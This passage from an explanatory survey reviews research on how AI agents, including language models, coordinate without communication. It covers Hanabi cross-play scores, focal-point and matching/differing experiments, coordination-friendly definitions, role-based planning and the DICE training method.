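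Suppose people in the passing-side game choose Right 90% of the time. An agent then scores 0.9 on average by choosing Right and 0.1 by choosing Left. With λ = 0.5, the policy that maximises the formula chooses Right about 98% of the time. An agent trained only by self-play would be just as likely to settle on Left as on Right.

Diplodocus drew λ from a range of values to represent different kinds of player, but used a low λ for its own moves. It could therefore predict human-like play from others and choose a strong response. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. They also ranked first and third by Elo, a rating that takes opponents' strength into account.

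### Where scores now stand

Hanabi agents that coordinate almost perfectly with each other can do badly with unfamiliar partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides bots trained on more than 100,000 human games as partners for testing this. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired agents with these bots and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows written conventions that human players use.

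| Two-player Hanabi agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-like bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small randomness bonus | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Large randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

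Off-Belief Learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if they came from a specified reference policy. For the last two rows, Chirra and colleagues gave a language model a description of the human conventions and had it write a program that plays Hanabi. The hybrid is a neural network trained by self-play and penalized for departing from such a program's moves.

The large bonus raised the cross-play score by almost nine points, but it lowered the score with the human-like bots by about two points and raised the score with the Will-Hanabi bot by less than half a point. The hybrid's high scores came partly from conventions that people had already written down, so they aren't evidence that agents can coordinate with people without prior agreement. Chirra and colleagues caution that success with bots doesn't establish that agents will coordinate well with real people.

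Programs written by language models also have the best cross-play scores in two games where the researchers supplied no conventions. In nine-card Yokai with perfect memory, programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 together, compared with 4.8 for other-play. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, where partners have to form a convention as they play, ordinary self-play agents averaged 145 with their training partners and −81 with agents from other runs, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 and 172 respectively. Some of these programs detect when their partner departs from the current convention and adopt a new one during the game.

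## Do language model agents coordinate without communication?

A language model can also play a game without being trained on it, by reading a description and replying with an action. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so the same options may stand out to all of them. That should help agents match each other's choices, but make it harder for them to make different choices from one another.

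### Matching and differing

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, others earned a reward if their answer matched a partner's, and the rest earned one if it differed. Each model did every task 50 times under each of the three instructions, in separate conversations.

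The table gives the average agreement rate, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers to the same question are the same.

| Who answers | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Pairs of different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

When matching was rewarded, copies of a model matched each other's answers more than twice as often as people did. This advantage also existed without a reward. The reward raised the models' agreement rate by 14 percentage points and people's by 17.

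The models changed their answers to suit the game. The share of answers that were 1 rose from 5.8% when they could name any positive number to 78.8% when they had to match. This didn't help every model coordinate. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 89% of the time without a reward and 79% with one, so thinking about a partner seems to have made them harder to predict.

When copies of the same model were rewarded for giving different answers, they still agreed 27% of the time. Two agents choosing at random from four answers would agree slightly less often, 25% of the time. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, about as often as when they were rewarded for matching.

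Ballestero and colleagues give an example of why this could matter. Two firms hire from the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm's AI agent can study either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If the agents study different sources, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive. If they study the same one, they make the same mistakes and the share falls to 69%.

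### Why copies struggle to differ

Copies of a model, like the two identical vehicles at the one-lane passage, can act differently only if they choose randomly or receive different inputs.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood the task. When they had to give different answers, they mostly discussed choosing something obscure. But copies of the same model that look for an obscure answer in the same way can easily choose the same one.

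The researchers then had 14 of the models list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. Copies agreed 12% of the time, down from 26% for the same models in the main experiment. The models could therefore produce many valid answers and randomise better than they had before, although 12% is still three times the human rate.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also helped copies differ. But it made them worse at matching, so no single setting is best for a user who doesn't know which kind of game an agent will face. Even at the highest temperatures the models allowed, people were still better than models at differing and worse at matching.

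Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points when the goal was to match and lowered it by only 2 points when the goal was to differ. Giving each copy a persona based on one of the human participants brought the results closer to the human ones, but people still differed from each other more reliably. Pairing different models had a much larger effect, cutting agreement from 27% to 8%.

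Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better.

### Do models and people share focal points?

Models that often agree with each other may still choose different answers from people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people from a 2010 study in Amsterdam and Nottingham. About 50 people in each city had answered 14 multiple-choice questions, and in some tasks their goal was to match a partner.

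The researchers measured success with the coordination index. If n participants answer a question and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The coordination index is the chance that two participants picked at random chose the same option. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised index, which is about 1 if everyone chooses at random. For example, if eight of ten people choose one of five options and the other two both choose a second option, the index is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/90, or about 0.64, and the normalised index is about 3.2 out of a possible 5.

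The main comparison pooled seven openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. They did about as well as people at matching in Amsterdam but clearly worse in Nottingham, partly, it seems, because different families favour different options. In Nottingham, the Llama models had an average normalised index of 2.50 among themselves and the Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people.

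People did much better on questions where one option had an obvious place in ordinary life:

- Asked to choose among five times of the week, most people picked Saturday night, while the models split between two options.
- Asked to choose a prize, most people picked money and had an index of 4.33. The models most often picked chocolate and scored 2.71.
- Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida. The models tended to take whichever option came first.

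Taking the first option is a poor rule here, because the researchers shuffled the list.

Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning didn't reliably improve coordination. The larger version often wrote a long justification and then took the first option anyway. Longer reasoning can also turn up more reasons to choose something unusual. Given a list of years, many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number, while people tended to pick 2000. When the prompt mentioned Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 at high effort because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. Having a reason to choose a year isn't enough to coordinate, because an agent also has to know which reason its partner will act on.

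The researchers had more success with a "culture" prompt, which told a model that it came from Nottingham, that its partner was a person from Nottingham, and that it should choose what both of them would like to do or have. This raised the index for the Saturday night question to 4.74, and the pooled models now matched or beat people in both cities. Two other prompts had little overall effect. One recommended the option most unlike the rest, and the second listed properties that make an option stand out.

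It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from thinking about culture. The original prompt described the partner as another language model, so the new prompt changed both the partner and the setting. Every agent also received the same hint, which is a form of prior agreement.

The improvement is also mostly in how well models match other models, rather than people. When the researchers combined answers from people and GPT-oss-120B, the Nottingham index was 0.87 lower than for people alone, and with the culture prompt it was still 0.49 lower. For example, when the prompt for the question about American places recommended the most unusual option, nearly all the models chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their index was 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88, but people had mostly chosen Florida.

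Models did better with people when the board offered a clear cue. In the Bargaining Table game, two players each have a square on a board and privately assign every disc on it to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, the player assigned it gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of its value. With five discs, there are 32 ways to agree completely, and each is an equilibrium. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss with recorded human choices, and the two sides earned a combined 60.8 points, compared with 51.5 for two people. A simple rule that gives each disc to the nearer player scored higher still, earning 65.6 with the same human choices.

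### Do copies of a model beat the equilibrium?

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared models with an equilibrium instead of with people. They gave 13 models one-shot games with two to ten actions and told each that the other players were running the same model. They rotated the action labels so a model couldn't succeed just by favouring the first option.

If a is the agents' total payoff, the score is

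(a − N)/(O − N) when a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) when it is lower.

O is the best possible total and W is the worst. N is the total in the symmetric equilibrium that is worst for the group. A score of 0 means the agents did as well as in that equilibrium, and a score of 1 means they got the best possible total.

In the give-way game, N is 0.75, O is 4 and W is −8. Two vehicles score 1 if one goes and the other waits, which is a Nash equilibrium. Two hunters who both hunt the stag are also in equilibrium and score 1. So a high score often means that the agents found a better equilibrium. Agents have to leave equilibrium to score above 0 only in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where the single equilibrium is bad for everyone.

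Models differ widely in how often they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination rates across the 25 models varied much less, from 62% to 85%. Most of those games lasted several rounds, though, so the models could respond to earlier rounds.

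In Sinishaw and colleagues' two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, including divergence games, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three.

The divergence result would be surprising if the copies had no way to tell themselves apart. In the give-way game, two vehicles that follow the same program can average a total of at most 1, a score of only 0.08. To score much higher, agents need to act on some difference between them. The experiment labelled one copy Player 1 and the other Player 2, so the stronger models most likely used those labels as roles. That would be a sensible convention, but not coordination between indistinguishable agents.

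The other 11 models were much smaller, and several scored below −0.5 in divergence games. In a game with two actions where agents get 1 for differing and 0 for matching, a score of −0.5 means that they differ only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they chose by coin toss. Knowing that they faced a copy may even have hurt these models, if each expected the other to reason as it did and then made the same choice anyway.

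Sinishaw and colleagues also tested games between two teams of two or three agents each. Payoffs depended only on how many members of a team chose each action. With two actions, a few models scored above 0 in several types of game. With three actions, nearly all the scores were negative, and Gemma 4 e4B's score in the team coordination game fell from 0.13 to −0.12. This is good evidence that small models struggle in teams, but little evidence about frontier models, since the researchers left out Gemini and GPT because of the cost.

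### Agents from different developers

Copies of the same model at least share habits, which different models may not. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) studied agents that have to coordinate with a different model the first time they meet. One of its tests was the cat-and-dog game from the previous section, in which Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess which it is.

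A correct guess again earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can use a light as a free signal, pay 5 to remove the wall between them so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a payoff of 1. If she doesn't end it, Bob can refuse to guess and take 0.5.

Without an agreed meaning for the light, Bob has no reason to prefer "on means cat" to "on means dog".

1. If Bob guesses after seeing the light, he is right half the time, so guessing is worth 0 on average. He should take the 0.5.
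2. Using the light is therefore worth only 0.5 to Alice, and ending the game is worth 1.
3. Removing the wall is worth −5 + 10 = 5, because Bob then always guesses correctly.

Suppose instead that Alice expects Bob to guess after seeing the light, and thinks he will read it her way with probability q. Using the light then has an expected payoff of 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which is more than the safe payoff of 5 only if q is above 3/4. She should be fairly confident about the convention before she gives up the safe payoff.

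Many models were too confident. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and noted that neither meaning was more natural, then turned on the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2 played Bob and decided that a light would naturally warn of a dog. Gemini coordinated well with copies of itself because it always used the same convention, but this didn't help it coordinate with other models.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy could make coordination worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time when it wasn't told this. When it was told, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal was there.

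Greater capability didn't reliably help either. The small Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did badly. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol went only from 6% to 11%. Extra reasoning tended to lower the scores of two smaller models because they more often imagined that a convention already existed.

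Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs for both roles in advance, then paired programs from separate runs:

| Average score in the cat-and-dog game | Program with itself | Separate runs of one model | Different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary instructions | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| With a coordination-friendly definition | 5.50 | 4.55 | 4.46 |

Many programs relied on alphabetical order, which can be applied in several ways even though it seems like a good shared rule. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", so off could mean cat. Some programs instead put "on" first. In German the order of the animals reverses, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

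As the previous section described, newer models wrote programs that coordinated much better in Hanabi and Overcooked. Those games last many turns, so a program can detect a mismatch and adapt, while Alice gets only one chance to signal. Having time to adapt also helped agents in Hayler and colleagues' tests. Agents that chose each move as they went nearly always got past copies of themselves in a narrow tunnel much like the one-lane passage.

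### Coordination-friendly definitions

The second row of the table shows the researchers' proposed remedy, a coordination-friendly definition. This is a short text, shared by all the developers, that tells agents which kinds of plan to avoid. The handwritten version rules out any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. An agent asks whether another signalling convention would work equally well, and whether two symmetric players could swap roles. If either answer is yes, the agent should look for a different plan.

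Giving the models the definition works very well in the cat-and-dog game. The researchers tried all 16 ways of assigning the roles to Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, with five games for each. Average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the definition, but every game ended with a score of 5 when the models had it. Giving the models examples of successful coordination in other games was much less reliable.

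Like other-play, the definition discourages agents from relying on arbitrary labels. The developers have to agree on the definition beforehand, but not on what a light means, and they don't even have to know which game their agents will play.

Giving agents the definition of Nash equilibrium may lead them to give up on conventions they could have formed. In a ten-round version of the game, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points with a copy of itself without the definition, because the two could settle on a meaning for the signals early. With the definition, it chose the safe option every round and got 50 points.

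The ban on reversible roles also causes problems when agents need different roles. In the give-way game, "northbound goes" and "southbound goes" are mirror images, so a strict reading of the ban rules out both good equilibria. A similar problem arose in a game where two agents had to cross a fragile bridge one at a time. Grok 4.1 Fast failed 14% of the time without the definition and 30% with it, because each agent sometimes waited for the other to start.

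Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for a better definition by trial and error. Under the resulting definition, agents should prefer actions that still make sense under several interpretations by a partner. It is about a third as long as the handwritten version. It worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast playing with itself, but brought only modest gains for programs written by different models. Neither version improved scores in a small form of Hanabi.

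### Using roles to divide the work

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that a coordination-friendly definition handles badly, in which agents have to split up for some tasks and work together on others. In one test, two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight balls. An agent got a ball in the competitive version only if the other agent chose a different one, while the cooperative version required both to choose the same ball.

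At temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness, the agents never completed the competitive version. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels didn't determine which agent should take which ball. A higher temperature helped the agents separate but made the cooperative version harder, the same trade-off that Ballestero and colleagues found.

Randomising has a limit even when agents do it perfectly. If two agents choose independently with the same probabilities, they pick different balls at most 7/8 of the time when eight are left, 5/6 when six are left, 3/4 when four are left and 1/2 when two are left. The chance of finishing in four steps without a collision is therefore at most

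7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%.

The researchers also tried having each agent predict the other's choice and respond to it. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time in the cooperative version, where the agents did well even without them, but only about 30% of the time in the competitive version.

Theory of Scene replaces the prediction with a fixed series of questions. Each agent works out whether the roles already divide the work, then whether each target needs one agent, several agents together or several stages in order. It uses the answers to plan for the whole team and carries out its role's part. With eight balls on a table, for example, both agents might assign the balls from left to right, the first to the Leader and the second to the Follower, and so act on the same plan without discussing it.

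This raised the success rate across the ball task and two similar settings from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%. It also improved results in GovSim, where agents share a limited resource, and in Overcooked.

These large gains depend on a lot of preparation. Someone has to give every agent the same questions and a distinct role, and the agents have to see the same scene. This makes the method much like the vehicles' serial numbers, except that the agents work out the rule for each situation instead of receiving it in advance. The agents also act over many steps, so they can recover if their first plans don't match, which two strangers making a single choice couldn't do. Agents built on different models might divide the same work differently.

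### Training a team towards one equilibrium

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, argue that unclear equilibrium selection is a major reason teams of language models often do no better than one good model. One agent might start dividing a problem into parts while another expects every agent to solve the whole problem and then debate the answers. Either approach could work if all the agents followed it.

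DICE adds a reward for randomness to each agent's payoff, much like the bonus that improved cross-play in Hanabi. If this reward is large enough relative to the agents' influence on each other, the modified game has only one equilibrium, and training can move steadily towards it.

The passing-side game shows how this works, and also why a unique equilibrium isn't necessarily a good one. If the other vehicle picks Left with probability p, Left is worth 2p − 1 more than Right. With a randomness reward of strength τ, the best response is to pick Left with probability

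1 / (1 + e^(−(2p − 1)/τ)).

When τ is at least ½, the only equilibrium is for each vehicle to pick Left half the time, so they collide half the time. When τ is smaller, two more equilibria appear, near Left-Left and Right-Right, and the vehicles again face the problem of selecting the same one. Randomness can therefore help a team settle on a convention only if something else already favours that convention.

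Real tasks are rarely so symmetric, and DICE improved results on them. One version, which learns to adjust the models' prompts without changing the models, beat comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points on six reasoning and planning benchmarks. Another version trains the models and beat comparable methods by 8.5 points. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the condition for a unique equilibrium can be too strict for large models and use it mainly as a guide to design, so their theorem may not explain these gains.

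DICE optimises the team before use, so it isn't a method for agents that meet without preparation. Its agents can also share a public record, such as a group chat or feedback from a judge. The theory allows that record to be empty, but the benchmark gains don't show how well the agents would coordinate without it.
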